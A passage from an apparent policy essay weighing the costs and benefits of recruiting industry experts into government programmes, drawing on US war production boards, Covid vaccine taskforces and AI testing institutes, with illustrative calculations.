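Moss and Carpenter also ask how much harm the influence does. Capture is strong if the loss from industry influence is greater than the programme's public benefit minus its cost, which makes the programme worse than having none. Otherwise it is weak. On the British government's lowest estimate, the vaccine programme would bring £10 billion in benefits for about £5 billion in spending, so industry influence would have had to waste another £5 billion to make the programme not worth having. That test is very generous to the recruits. A fairer one would compare the programme with the same programme under different staff, and a much smaller loss could then make recruiting from the industry the worse choice.

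Because Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent, they also would not call it capture if a former executive favoured the industry out of conviction and no company had done anything to bring it about, however much it harmed the public. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases. It is a sensible standard for condemning or abolishing an agency, but a minister choosing who should advise on a contract can act on much weaker evidence, such as a candidate's motive to favour the industry.

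## The case for recruiting under conditions

A minister who suspects, but cannot prove, that industry recruits are biased has two options between accepting them on any terms and turning them all away. The state can recruit from industry but bind the recruits with rules, or it can use them only until it has staff and legal powers of its own.

By the early 1960s the US federal government was spending over $10 billion a year on research and development, much of it on missiles and space, compared with about $100 million in the late 1930s. Companies, universities and other outside bodies did more than 80 per cent of the work. President Kennedy asked for a review, and the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962) advised him to keep relying heavily on outsiders. But it also called for rules on conflicts of interest and warned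 that the government was losing its own technical competence.

### Binding the recruits

American officials deal with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, disqualification (recusal) and divestiture, which the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* calls the "three-D" method. The first position also requires that recruits serve for a fixed term and that a full-time official sign every decision.

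Recruiting under conditions gives supporters of recruitment most of what they want, because the state still gets people from industry within weeks. Since money and job prospects can sway even honest people, as critics argue, the state can ask recruits to sell their shares without first showing that they are corrupt.

Divestment and recusal address current financial interests. Kennedy's February 1962 standard was that advisers should not advise on a question whose outcome would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the organisation they served. The Bureau of the Budget endorsed a similar bar for companies, under which a firm with a contract to give technical advice on a weapon should not later seek the contract to build it. A government could set the same condition for any company that lends it staff.

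A fixed term limits how long a recruit has influence, but it also brings the next job search closer, so it needs a waiting period. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for safety rules on the most capable models, suggests rotating roles inside the regulator. An official who moves from overseeing one company to another has less time to grow close to either, but also less time to understand them. Short service can also loosen the rules that apply to a recruit. According to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006), some restrictions are looser for people who work for the government for 130 days a year or less.

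Recusal does little about a shared outlook. According to *Employees Entering Government*, a federal guide, the law lets employees work on a few very broad matters even when their own finances are affected. Deciding which dangers an AI institute should test for might be one of these. Recusal is also awkward in an industry with few companies. The Justice Department keeps its employees out of matters involving a former employer for a year. If an institute that tested models from four companies did the same, a recruit from one of them might miss the quarter of the work he or she knew best.

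Some recruits may fall outside the conflict-of-interest rules. The federal standards of conduct, published in the eCFR, forbid employees to hold financial interests that conflict with their duties. But Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* notes that American ethics regulation depends mainly on whether someone is an employee, and Moncef Slaoui, for example, was a contractor. Anyone who takes the first position should want rules based on the work recruits do, whatever their contract.

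The official's signature is then the main protection against advice that is honest but reflects the industry's way of seeing problems. The Bureau of the Budget wanted enough competence inside government to stop outside advice becoming "de facto technical decisionmaking". But the official may also have conflicts of interest. Public Citizen's *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* found apparent conflicts among more than one in four of President Trump's senior appointees at the department that houses CAISSI. An apparent conflict does not show that anyone made a bad decision, but it would make it hard for a minister to present that official's signature as a safeguard.

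### Recruits as a bridge

People who take the second position accept that a government in an emergency cannot wait to train its own specialists. They agree with the critics that once the recruits leave, the state may be unable to check what companies tell it, even if the recruits obeyed every rule. They therefore argue that recruits should also train their successors, and that ministers should seek legal powers so that access to the companies' products depends less on goodwill.

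The Bureau of the Budget described how decisions to contract out work, each "wholly justified when considered on its own merits", can together make the government reliant on contractors and erode its ability to manage its programmes. Contractors had made this worse by competing with the government for scarce scientists. The Bureau proposed giving government scientists more challenging work, fewer layers of review and better pay.

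It accepted the use of companies for much development work, provided the government was a "sophisticated buyer" that knew what it wanted and how to get it. But it described regulation as likely to need direct federal capability. On this view, a vaccine taskforce could rely on industry for longer than an AI testing institute could.

*Frontier AI Regulation* argues that a regulator with too little expertise is more open to capture because it knows so much less than the companies. This is a reason not to simply keep industry people out. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that officials need technical fluency even to ask meaningful questions. Handing oversight to someone else would not remove the need for expertise. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators sell their services to AI companies under government supervision, but concedes that the government would still need more technical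 experts of its own.

American bills from 2026 suggest what building that capacity might involve. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the testing centre, then called CAISI, which is ten times its present budget. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and pay critical technical experts above the normal government scale, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* explains that another bill, H.R. 9363, would set up a centre but forbid it to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Without those powers, the centre would still need the companies' goodwill. A member proposed letting it hire enough technical experts to do its job, but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science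 Committee.

A Senate bill draws on both positions. It would extend until 2035 a federal standards agency's special power to hire technical experts, and put new rules on temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). But those rules concern research security, so a fellow could presumably satisfy them while owning shares in an AI company.

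A government's own institute does not guarantee impartial tests either, because politicians can put pressure on testers who owe nothing to the companies. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

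A government can combine the two positions, as the Bureau of the Budget advised, but they lead to different decisions about particular people. Suppose a former AI company researcher with no shares left has done well at an institute and is nearing the end of a three-year term. If the rules have worked, supporters of the first position would have no objection to another term. Supporters of the second would prefer to give the job to a deputy trained in government, even at some loss of skill. Or suppose a manufacturing expert can join a vaccine programme for three months while still on a drug company's payroll. Supporters of the first position would keep the expert away from any decision affecting the company. Supporters of the second might worry less, because the arrangement will soon end.

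### Putting figures on the trade-off

Whether recruiting is worthwhile depends on four quantities. It pays if:

**weeks saved × value of a week > expected cost of bias + later cost of dependence**

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. The figures below are invented to illustrate this calculation unless a source is named, and they leave out dependence at first.

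Suppose recruits save a vaccine-buying programme eight weeks, each worth £500 million. The gain is £4 billion. If the recruits' bias misdirects 5 per cent of a £5 billion budget, it costs £250 million, so they would be worth having if they saved just over half a week. The conclusion also holds if time is worth less. British officials' lowest estimate of the benefit of vaccines works out at about £190 million a week, which would still make eight weeks worth about £1.5 billion.

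Now suppose that recruits let an AI institute begin testing eight weeks sooner, and that each week is worth £20 million. The gain is only £160 million. If the recruits' leniency adds two percentage points to the chance of missing a danger that does £10 billion of harm, the expected cost is £200 million, so recruiting them leads to an expected net loss of £40 million.

A divestment rule could reverse that result. Suppose recruits take two weeks to sell their shares, and the delay cuts the gain to £120 million. If the rule also reduces the added chance of a miss to half a percentage point, with an expected cost of £50 million, recruiting them leaves the institute £70 million better off.

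| Invented case | Value of time saved | Expected cost of bias | Result before dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying, no divestment rule | 8 × £500m = £4bn | 5% of £5bn = £250m | Gain of £3.75bn |
| Buying, with the rule | 6 × £500m = £3bn | Nothing, at best | Gain of £3bn at most |
| Oversight, no divestment rule | 8 × £20m = £160m | 2% of £10bn = £200m | Loss of £40m |
| Oversight, with the rule | 6 × £20m = £120m | 0.5% of £10bn = £50m | Gain of £70m |

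The same rule would be a mistake for the vaccine programme. A two-week delay would cost £1 billion, and the rule could save at most £250 million even if it removed all the bias. The buyers could still use rules that take almost no time, such as a disclosure form that a recruit can fill in overnight.

Dependence matters most when the gain is small. Suppose that relying on recruits costs the AI institute £20 million a year, because companies can withhold information or set terms. Under the divestment rule, the institute gains six weeks only once but bears this cost every year, so after four years the cost reaches £80 million and exceeds the £70 million gain. If the institute instead spent £20 million on training and ended its dependence after two years, the total cost would be £60 million, leaving a gain of £10 million. But if dependence cost only £5 million a year, the institute would do better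 over those four years to keep relying on recruits and not pay for the training. The choice between the two positions therefore depends partly on a cost that is very hard to measure.

The oversight result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. An American bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts property damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic, according to PolicyRisk. If the missed danger caused £1 billion of harm instead of £10 billion, the expected cost of bias would be £20 million, and recruiting would be worthwhile even without a divestment rule. If it caused £100 billion of harm, the expected cost would be £500 million even with the rule, and recruiting would not be worthwhile.

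### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out public trust, which even an unbiased recruit can damage. Birhane and colleagues argue that officials' ties to AI companies make the public doubt that institutions will scrutinise those companies, although their study of news articles did not measure this effect. If trust falls, people could refuse a vaccine and ministers could ignore a test result they do not believe.

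Some harms have no agreed price. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but this test is separate from the $1 billion threshold, and the definition does not imply that the two are worth the same. The calculation also treats a one-in-fifty chance of losing £10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of £200 million. A government might reasonably pay more than £200 million to avoid the risk, particularly if the companies would benefit from the faster launch while other people would suffer the harm.

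The added chance of missing a danger is probably the hardest figure to estimate. Two per cent is one extra miss in 50 cases and half a per cent is one in 200, so an institute might need hundreds of comparable cases to tell the two rates apart. The figure could be negative, because experienced recruits know where to look and a slightly lenient expert may miss fewer dangers than an impartial beginner.

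### What the evidence must settle

Four cruxes follow from the sum:

1. **How much time did recruits save?** In the invented buying case, just over half a week is enough to justify them. In the oversight case without a divestment rule, they would have to save more than ten weeks.
2. **Did recruits favour their own firms or the whole industry, and by how much?** Bias would have to misdirect 80 per cent of the vaccine budget to cancel the gain from speed. In oversight without the rule, an added chance of 1.6 per cent would do it. A good record in buying is therefore weak evidence that recruits can safely judge products.
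3. **Do the rules remove more bias than they cost in delay and lost recruits?** If divestment cuts the added chance to half a per cent, it can take up to five and a half weeks before recruiting for oversight stops paying. A rule that drives away the best candidates could cost more than the delay.
4. **Could the state have managed without the firms, and does its reliance on them shrink?** If universities or government laboratories could have supplied the same skills as quickly, recruits saved no time and there was no reason to accept their bias. If they could not, it matters whether the state used the recruits' time in office to train its own people.

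## Did executives on the American war boards favour their industries?

The American war boards have faced more inquiries than the vaccine programmes or the AI institutes. Senators questioned the businessmen of 1917 and those of 1942, and a House subcommittee investigated their Korean War successors in 1955. The inquiries showed that executives often ran the government's dealings with their own industries. There is fair evidence that this slowed the change to war production in early 1942, but much weaker evidence that executives steered contracts to their own companies.

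### Both sides of the table

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with few officials who understood industry. Koistinen (1967), in *The "Industrial-Military Complex" in Historical Perspective*, wrote that this shortage was why businessmen in temporary government jobs planned and carried out much of the mobilisation. They worked at first through the Council of National Defense, made up of six cabinet secretaries, and its Advisory Commission, chaired by Daniel Willard of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad. According to *The Progressive Era*, a hostile account by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, the commission became the council's real operating agency.

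Committees of businessmen advised the commission on particular trades. Such a committee could tell the Army what its members' factories could make and what a fair price would be, and the Army might then buy from the same factories. The Senate's military affairs committee questioned witnesses at length about conflicts of interest on these bodies, especially the Committee on Supplies. The business writer Michael Martorelli describes the early subcommittees as headed largely by businessmen "seeking to protect their own interests". Motives are hard to check after a century, but even a well-meaning wool manufacturer who has to name a fair price for cloth will probably choose one at which his own mill makes a profit.

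Congress then made the arrangement unworkable by passing the Food Control Law. *American Business Experts in the War* (Holbeach, 1918), published in Vanity Fair, explained that under this law a company could not sell to the government if any of its officers served the government in any capacity. Businessmen who had joined the committees to help found that they had shut their own associates out of government work. By February 1918 the government was replacing the committees with individual experts, each in charge of one commodity, who had given up their private business for the rest of the war.

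Holbeach was delighted with the change, but his list of the new section heads shows that they were still closely tied to the trades they supervised. Someone from the American Woolen Company ran the wool section, a machine-tool maker ran machine tools, a man from the Waukesha Motor Company ran automobiles, and R. H. Downman of the National Lumber Manufacturers' Association ran lumber. They had left their companies only until the war ended, so each could expect to return to the trade he was supervising.

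### What Baruch's board achieved

Bernard Baruch took over the War Industries Board on 4 March 1918, eight months before the armistice. Under him, the head of a commodity section represented the government and dealt with a war service committee that represented the companies. This was an improvement on 1917, when the same people could represent both sides. But section heads still came from business, and Koistinen concluded in his later book that the board "inextricably combined public and private interests".

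*A "Dollar-a-Year Man" in Government* (1967) examines one of these officials, George Peek, who came from the plough maker Deere & Company. Earlier writers had mostly argued over whether such men were patriotic. The article assumes they were and examines what they thought patriotism required. For some, it probably included keeping American industry much as it was. Koistinen found that preserving the economic status quo in wartime was a central idea of Howard Coffin, who had led the pre-war survey of American factories. An official with that aim could protect a whole industry without thinking of his own company.

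The board's effect on production seems to have been small. Rockoff (2004), in *Until it's Over, Over There*, plotted monthly steel output and industrial production and found that both had nearly peaked by the time the United States entered the war. Most of the expansion came before then, while European governments were placing orders. Private employers outside farming added about 2.5 million workers between 1914 and 1916, but only 790,000 in the next two years. The board's plan to allocate all American steel took effect in June 1918, five months before the fighting ended. Federal spending rose from $85 million a month in January 1917 to more than $2 billion a month two years later, and Rockoff thinks this spending accounted for most of the mobilisation of industry.

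A board that sets priorities can be useful even if total output stays the same, because it can send steel to destroyers instead of office buildings. Graphs of total production would not show this benefit. Allocation could certainly have been better. During the winter of 1917–18, an early attempt to give war goods priority on the railways left long lines of loaded wagons with nobody to unload them, and coal deliveries almost stopped. But the reference work 1914-1918-online judges that Baruch's board failed to co-ordinate the economy as fully as people had hoped, and the armed forces went on setting their own priorities.

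The steel companies did benefit from the board. With prices fixed and order books full, they had been under pressure from the Army, the Navy, the railways and the shipping authorities, which all wanted their steel first. Now the companies could send the complaints to Baruch. This was convenient for them and perhaps for the country too. It is often hard to tell whether a recruit has favoured an industry when the same decision may help both.

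### Nelson's executives and the Truman Committee

Roosevelt brought executives back in 1940, and by early 1942 hundreds of them were working in Washington for a dollar a year or for nothing. Some held posts where they could greatly help their industries. The War Production Board had branches that each handled a group of industries. The branches dealt with questions such as how much metal a civilian industry could still have, and when its factories should switch from making radios or refrigerators to making weapons. The chief of the Bureau of Industry Branches was Philip Reed, the chairman of General Electric, which made both radios and refrigerators.

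Senator Harry Truman of Missouri, a former small businessman, had been investigating the defence programme since March 1941. He had proposed the inquiry after warning that defence contracts could make big companies bigger and drive small ones out of business, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. His committee's members came from both parties and unanimously approved all 51 of its reports over seven years, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*, so party rivalry probably does not explain what they wrote about the executives.

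In January 1942 the committee likened dollar-a-year men to lobbyists. Donald Nelson told the senators that he could not do without them. Time called the open argument "a real fight" and a hopeful sign after the muffled quarrels of the older defence agencies. The committee disliked the arrangement but let Nelson keep his executives on the understanding that he would be responsible for the results.

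The senators objected to the dollar-a-year men's company salaries, but not to industry experience. In April, according to extracts in the trade paper American Aviation Daily, they asked the board to put aircraft planning under "a trained aircraft production executive drafted from the industry". *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a point-by-point reply, answered that the board's Aircraft Branch was already doing such planning.

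### Guthrie's charges

Robert Guthrie, a War Production Board official, resigned in the spring of 1942 because, he said, the board's dollar-a-year men were generally "putting a brake" on the war effort, according to Time's *The Pain and the Necessity*. His complaint was about conversion, the switch of existing factories from civilian goods to war goods. Truman's *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (1942) gave 32 pages to the charges, particularly as they affected the industries under the board's Consumers' Durable Goods Branch. Factories that made durable goods, such as refrigerators and washing machines, had metal, machine tools and skilled workers that the war programme wanted.

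The companies had good commercial reasons to put off conversion. Customers who expected shortages were keen to buy, and a manufacturer that converted early would lose those sales to slower competitors. After the war, its old customers might be used to another brand. It might also have to tear out a production line before it had a firm order for anything else. An official from the industry would have known all this in detail, and could have sincerely asked for another month's delay.

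The committee broadly sided with Guthrie. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, it concluded in June 1942 that the executives could not overcome a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", and suggested that this had held back war production. It also published a shorter report on the changes the War Production Board would need to make to complete conversion.

The committee spent much of its time on fraud and waste, but its word "subconscious" describes what James Kwak would later call cultural capture, which does not require bad faith. That March, The Economist had made a similar point about British businessmen in government. It thought that someone who had spent his life in a trade would see the pain of a necessary measure more clearly than the need for it. The same complaint in two countries suggests that the problem lay more in the position than in the particular people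 who held it.

It is harder to say how much of the delay was the executives' fault. The board was publicly urging conversion at the time. At its conference for the editors of business papers on 13 February 1942, Nelson explained why industry must convert and Reed set out the procedure (transcript in War Production Board, *Converting Industry*, 1942). If executives did slow conversion, they did it while carrying out the policy, one industry at a time. The Army and Navy may also have caused some of the delay, since a factory could not usefully convert until somebody had decided what it should make.

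The harm done by delay also depended on the month. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war economy. *Regulating the Flow of Materials* describes how slack in most of the economy disappeared only between the spring and autumn of 1942. So in February a refrigerator factory was using metal but not yet taking many workers away from war production. By September the same factory would have been doing much more harm.

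Guthrie's evidence deserves weight because he had seen the delay from inside. But showing that the executives caused it would require comparing industries whose branch chiefs came from the trade with similar industries whose chiefs did not, to see which converted faster. Without that comparison, the committee's finding is a well-informed judgement by people who had questioned the witnesses. It is still the best evidence from either world war that industry recruits slowed a crash programme.

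### Aluminium and the fear of surplus

Conversion used existing factories, but the country had to build new ones to get enough metal. Producers were also wary of this, because a smelter lasts for decades. A company that builds enough for a war of a few years may afterwards have far more capacity than it can use and face falling prices. When rearmament began, Alcoa was the only American company making new aluminium, so it would have borne the whole loss.

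Aircraft were the main reason more was needed. *War Production in 1944* (Krug, 1945), the War Production Board's report on its own work, put the weight of the airframes built in the 18 months to December 1941 at 95 million pounds. American factories built about ten times that weight in 1944 alone, a roughly fifteenfold rise in the monthly rate. Hardly anybody foresaw this. When Roosevelt asked in May 1940 for the capacity to build 50,000 planes, people thought the request fantastic, but the factories delivered 96,359 in 1944. A producer who planned for a figure that seemed sensible in 1940 would have fallen far short of what was needed.

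The Truman Committee was harsher on the companies. According to the Levin Center, it found that Alcoa and Standard Oil, which controlled important war materials through monopolies or patents, had deliberately held back substitutes or made supplies scarcer than necessary. The companies could have done this without help from any dollar-a-year executive, since a monopolist can hold back a programme simply because officials have nobody else to ask. Edward Stettinius and several of his early recruits to the raw materials section came from other trades, where they would not have learned how fast a company could build an aluminium smelter.

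A recruit from Alcoa might have known, but would have had the strongest reason of anyone to be cautious about a surplus. It was more practical for the government to carry the risk of a surplus itself. *Coordinating the War Agencies* records that subsidiaries of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, financed new plants for materials. A company running a smelter at public expense has less to lose if nobody wants the metal later.

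Krug reported that by 1944 the country had largely solved its problems with materials and factories, and that officials thought surpluses of some of them might become an embarrassment. The producers' fear of surplus capacity was therefore reasonable. But for the government, too much metal in 1944 was a far smaller problem than too little in 1942. An honest recruit who had spent a career worrying about surplus capacity could easily have treated the two as equally bad, and so might have delayed the programme by months.

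Some of the pressure to expand came from people without a background in industry. Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* described the economist Robert Nathan, whom Nelson put in charge of his planning committee, as having been "an all-out expansionist even in the early days of defense". In March 1943 the committee came under the supervision of Ralph Cordiner, a vice chairman of the War Production Board who had earlier worked for General Electric. The board's edition of the committee's minutes records that it held its final meeting on 1 April and that its members resigned soon afterwards. The committee's end may have been a defeat for the economists, or they may have felt their work was done, since the factories were built or on the way.

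### Who got the contracts

As Truman had feared, most of the contract money went to big companies. Between 1940 and 1944 the government placed about $175 billion of prime defence contracts with American corporations. A hundred companies received two thirds of this, and five of them received a fifth of the total (Kaen 2011, *World War II prime defence contractors*).

Big companies might have won most of this work whoever sat on the boards. A Truman biographer quoted by the U.S. Senate Historical Office thought it was never feasible to run an efficient war effort through tens of thousands of small firms. An Army officer who needed bombers quickly would go to a company that had already built aircraft, or at least cars, and let it find its own subcontractors. Contract spending also went largely to the states that had the most industrial capacity before the war.

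The armed services and a few other departments placed these contracts, not the executives on the War Production Board. But an executive on the board could help a company by getting it the steel it needed to fill an order, and a company with assured supplies was a safer choice for the next order.

The services' own buying offices also had businessmen in them. In the First World War, according to Koistinen, the people who helped the Army set up its central purchasing division included bankers from Kuhn, Loeb and Lehman Brothers and the presidents of Montgomery Ward and Western Electric. Looking only at the war boards might therefore miss some favouritism. However, *Thwarting the "Merchants of Death" Accusation*, by Eloranta and Wilson, found that military buying between the wars in the United States, Britain, Sweden and Finland was "surprisingly resistant to capture by business interests".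 Peacetime buyers, though, have more time to compare offers and fewer outsiders in their offices.

Kaen looked for signs of favouritism in the stock market. If the big contractors were getting unusually generous terms, their shares should have outperformed both the market and companies in the same industries without prime contracts. Kaen tracked returns from Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 to the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and found little evidence of favouritism.

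The share prices are useful evidence because investors had money at stake and no reason to flatter the government, but they do not rule out favouritism. High wartime taxes on profits could have taken back much of what a company gained from a generous contract. And if executives had protected a whole industry, contractors and other firms in that industry might have gained together, so comparing them would not have revealed the favouritism.

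Kaen also compared companies that held prime contracts with companies that did not, but testing whether lending an executive benefited a company requires comparing companies that had someone in Washington with those that did not. A researcher could list the employers of the dollar-a-year men, match each with a company of similar size and trade that sent nobody, and see whether the employers' share of contracts or materials rose after the appointments. Some of the information for the First World War has been in print since the 1930s, when a Senate inquiry into the munitions industry published the affiliations and sources of income of the War Industries Board's principal officials. Until someone makes the comparison for the Second World War, the concentration of contracts is poor evidence that executives favoured their own companies, because the capacity of the big firms explains it at least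 as well as favouritism does.

### How much of the output was the executives' doing

American factories produced $61.3 billion of munitions in 1944, when the whole economy produced $199 billion of goods and services. The munitions included 17,565 tanks and nearly 600,000 Army trucks. Combat munitions alone came to $43.5 billion, more than one and a half times Axis production that year. These figures come from Krug, who chaired the board and was proud of its work, but physical output such as tanks is easy to count.

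The best evidence in the executives' favour comes from before the board existed. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran the production side of the defence programme from mid-1940. By the time Roosevelt replaced him in January 1942, industry had delivered over 19,000 planes and 3,900 tanks, as well as 1.1 million tons of merchant ships. An article on Knudsen in Financial History (2012) argues that, without him, neither the United States nor its allies would have had the weapons for a long war. Politicians wanted a certain number of planes by a certain date, but Knudsen thought it more important to build a network of contractors and subcontractors that could keep growing. Somebody who had run car factories was more likely to think of that than a civil servant or an economist.

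But five million people were out of work at the end of those 18 months. *Industrial Mobilization* calls the American effort inefficient because the government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to settle on its final organisation. It argues that output in late 1943, though enormous, could have been higher. Both judgements of Knudsen's period may be right, since he could have laid the foundations well but had too little power or urgency to use the idle men and machines.

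Executives had been in Washington for a year and a half when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The attack made strong central control politically possible, as *Coordinating the War Agencies* explains, but it did not improve the executives' knowledge of production. That is a reason to give them less credit for output in 1942. Still, some of the plants that opened that year must have been planned under Knudsen. Rockoff notes that in the Second World War the United States built its factories before making munitions, sometimes to the annoyance of its allies. A graph of output cannot separate the effect of the new authority from that of the earlier building.

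Money mattered as much as it had in 1917. In 1940 Congress hastily voted more than $10.5 billion for defence, and later sums were far larger. Britain and France had been ordering American weapons since 1939. Pencavel observes in *American Workers' Experience with Socialism during the World Wars* that in both wars the state was the dominant buyer of many goods, and sometimes the only one. A manufacturer with one big customer will generally make what that customer wants, regardless of who conveys the request.

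The executives' work on priorities is a little easier to judge, because one system failed and another replaced it. Baruch had recommended rating contracts by urgency, so that producers would fill every A order before any B order. When the government tried this at length in the Second World War, officials gave an A to every contract they handled, and contractors passed their A ratings on to subcontractors. The board then added a higher rating, A1, which was overused in the same way. Rockoff calls this "priorities inflation".

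The Controlled Materials Plan replaced the ranking of claims with a limit on the total. Each agency received a quarterly allotment of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its own contractors, so an agency that promised too much to one had less for the others. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who designed the plan, came from business, but he was an investment banker with no steel or copper company to return to, and the problem he solved was closer to budgeting than to metallurgy.

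Nobody knows how many weeks the executives saved, but munitions output was so large that a few weeks would have outweighed the harm from favouring their industries. From the summer of 1943 the country was producing more than $5 billion of munitions a month, or over $1 billion a week. If the executives brought full production forward by two weeks, that was worth more than $2 billion. If they also delayed the conversion of the consumer industries by a month, and those industries could have made 5 per cent of the munitions, the delay cost about $250 million. These assumptions are guesses, and a delay in early 1942, when the Allies were losing, may have mattered more than its dollar value suggests. Even so, the executives could have done most of what Guthrie accused them of and still have been worth having. This argument supports employing people with industry experience, which the Truman Committee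 had also asked for, but it does not justify letting companies keep paying their salaries.

### The unpaid executives of the Korean War

The Korean War brought more executives to Washington after 1950. Officials called them WOCs, for "without compensation", though the companies that lent them usually kept paying their salaries. Many worked for the National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency that shared out scarce materials. In 1953, after the armistice, the department replaced it with the Business and Defense Services Administration, which also borrowed executives.

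In 1955 the House antitrust subcommittee, chaired by the New York Democrat Emanuel Celler, began hearings on executives who worked for the government while on company payrolls. Antitrust lawyers had an extra reason to worry, because an agency that brings together executives from rival companies gives them a chance to agree on matters they should compete over. The subcommittee reported in 1956 that these executives were running much of a Commerce Department agency's dealings with their own industries. It concluded that senior officials at the department had practically given up their responsibility for these decisions, and in many cases automatically approved what businessmen outside government had already decided.

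Celler was investigating a Republican administration, so party politics may have made the language harsher. But the finding goes further than the Truman Committee's. In 1942 the senators thought that executives were slowing down a policy that Nelson, at least, was trying to carry out. Celler's subcommittee described an agency in which hardly anyone represented the government. The executives of 1942 could also argue that the country needed tanks at once. By the time of Celler's hearings, the fighting in Korea had been over for two years, long enough for the Commerce Department to have hired and trained its own staff.

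## Did industry recruits make the Covid vaccine programmes faster?

Industry recruits probably sped up both vaccine programmes, though by much less than the record times suggest. Scientists had begun work on the vaccines before either programme existed, governments paid for production before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in. The recruits' contribution is easier to judge here than on the war boards because most of the important decisions have exact dates, so those made before the recruits arrived can be ruled out.

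### Who did what in Britain

The National Audit Office found that about two in five of the Vaccine Taskforce's staff in December 2020 came from outside the civil service (79.9 of 201.7 full-time equivalents). Some of these were consultants and contractors, so the number who had worked for drug companies was smaller. The taskforce expected to spend £91 million on running costs up to 2022–23, including its lawyers and consultants.

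Broadly, industry specialists assessed the vaccines, civil servants negotiated the contracts, and ministers approved them. Only around 50 of the roughly 190 candidates could start clinical trials in 2020. The taskforce narrowed these to 23 after considering the immune response and each company's ability to deliver, and prioritised 12 for detailed checks. Giovanni Della Cioppa, who did some of the checks, had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. The chief negotiator, Maddy McTernan, came from UK Government Investments, the state's corporate finance body. A panel of four ministers had met six times by 8 December and approved every vaccine contract.

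The industry specialists also influenced the negotiations. Bingham wrote that McTernan led the contracting once the industry team had "shaped out the scope of the proposed deal". Proposing how many doses to buy, and when, already affects the price. The ministers' approval of every contract doesn't show how closely they examined them. In the 1950s, Emanuel Celler's subcommittee found senior officials approving whatever businessmen put in front of them. But the British state did sometimes refuse requests, such as the £300 million that the taskforce's business case sought for manufacturing antibody treatments.

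### A scientist and a general

Two people led Operation Warp Speed. Moncef Slaoui, the dollar-a-year contractor from the drug industry, advised on which vaccines to back and how to develop them. General Gustave Perna, who had run the Army's supply command, was chief operating officer and managed logistics, from factory supplies to the delivery of doses. Officials in the health department and the Army signed the contracts.

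Britain had a similar pair in Bingham and Nick Elliott, the taskforce's director general, who had a military background. In both countries, an outsider who knew the industry worked with an insider who knew how to get things done in government.

Besides Slaoui, Warp Speed recruited Carlo de Notaristefani, who had run manufacturing at the drug company Teva, to advise on production. An adviser with that experience can see which shortage is about to stop a factory. Officials could then use their powers under a 1950 law to issue priority orders, much like those of the war boards, that put the factory at the front of the queue for filters or sterile bags.

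### What had started before they arrived

Moderna and American government scientists designed their vaccine in January 2020, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began. BioNTech also started work in January. The British government had supported Oxford University's vaccine technology since 2016, according to its 2023 report *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*.

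Oxford and AstraZeneca announced their partnership on 30 April, with a commitment to supply Britain. Bingham became chair on 16 May, and the government dates its deal for 100 million doses to 17 May. So officials and scientists must have done nearly all the work on Britain's largest order before Bingham's team existed. They had some help from industry through an advisory board that included company experts and had been meeting since early April.

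The American programme did little to speed up Pfizer's vaccine, the first to reach the public. Pfizer took no American government money to develop it. The government ordered 100 million doses in July for $1.95 billion, but would pay only on delivery. The order promised Pfizer a customer, but it would almost certainly have had customers anyway. The UK government's review gives companies' "huge incentives" as one reason for the speed, since many were willing to start manufacturing before they had a contract or an approval.

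The pandemic also sped up the results. Pfizer and Moderna both began their final trials on 27 July 2020. Results from such trials are available only once enough volunteers have caught the disease, and infections in the United States rose steeply that autumn.

In a statement accompanying her *Module 4 Report* (2026), Baroness Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, listed the taskforces fourth among six foundations of Britain's success. The other five were decades of research, the clinical research system, existing scientific networks, the state's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail, and the regulator's new methods. Hallett called the taskforces' work excellent but did not say how much of the speed came from each of the six.

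### Faster approvals

The business department's investment committee normally took four weeks to decide on a large proposal, but it decided on each of the taskforce's in seven to nine days. These faster decisions did not require any knowledge of vaccines, and the department had already used the same shortcut for projects connected with leaving the European Union.

Still, the recruits may have been why it used the shortcut again. The National Audit Office reported that the department shortened the process to match the pace the taskforce wanted, and Bingham had made rapid decisions and a direct line to the prime minister conditions of taking the job. An outsider whom ministers badly want can set terms like these before accepting a post, which civil servants can rarely do. That bargaining power may have mattered as much as Bingham's knowledge of biotechnology.

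Some of the other changes came too late to explain the early deals. In September 2020 the Treasury raised the department's limit for approving a single investment to £150 million, from £70 million. By then Britain had agreed at least outline terms for five of its seven vaccines.

### Did the recruits choose better?

The taskforce's business case gave any single vaccine a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective. If the chances were independent, a portfolio of seven would have contained at least one success with a probability of:

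- 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30 per cent, if each had a 5 per cent chance
- 1 − 0.90⁷ = 52 per cent, if each had a 10 per cent chance

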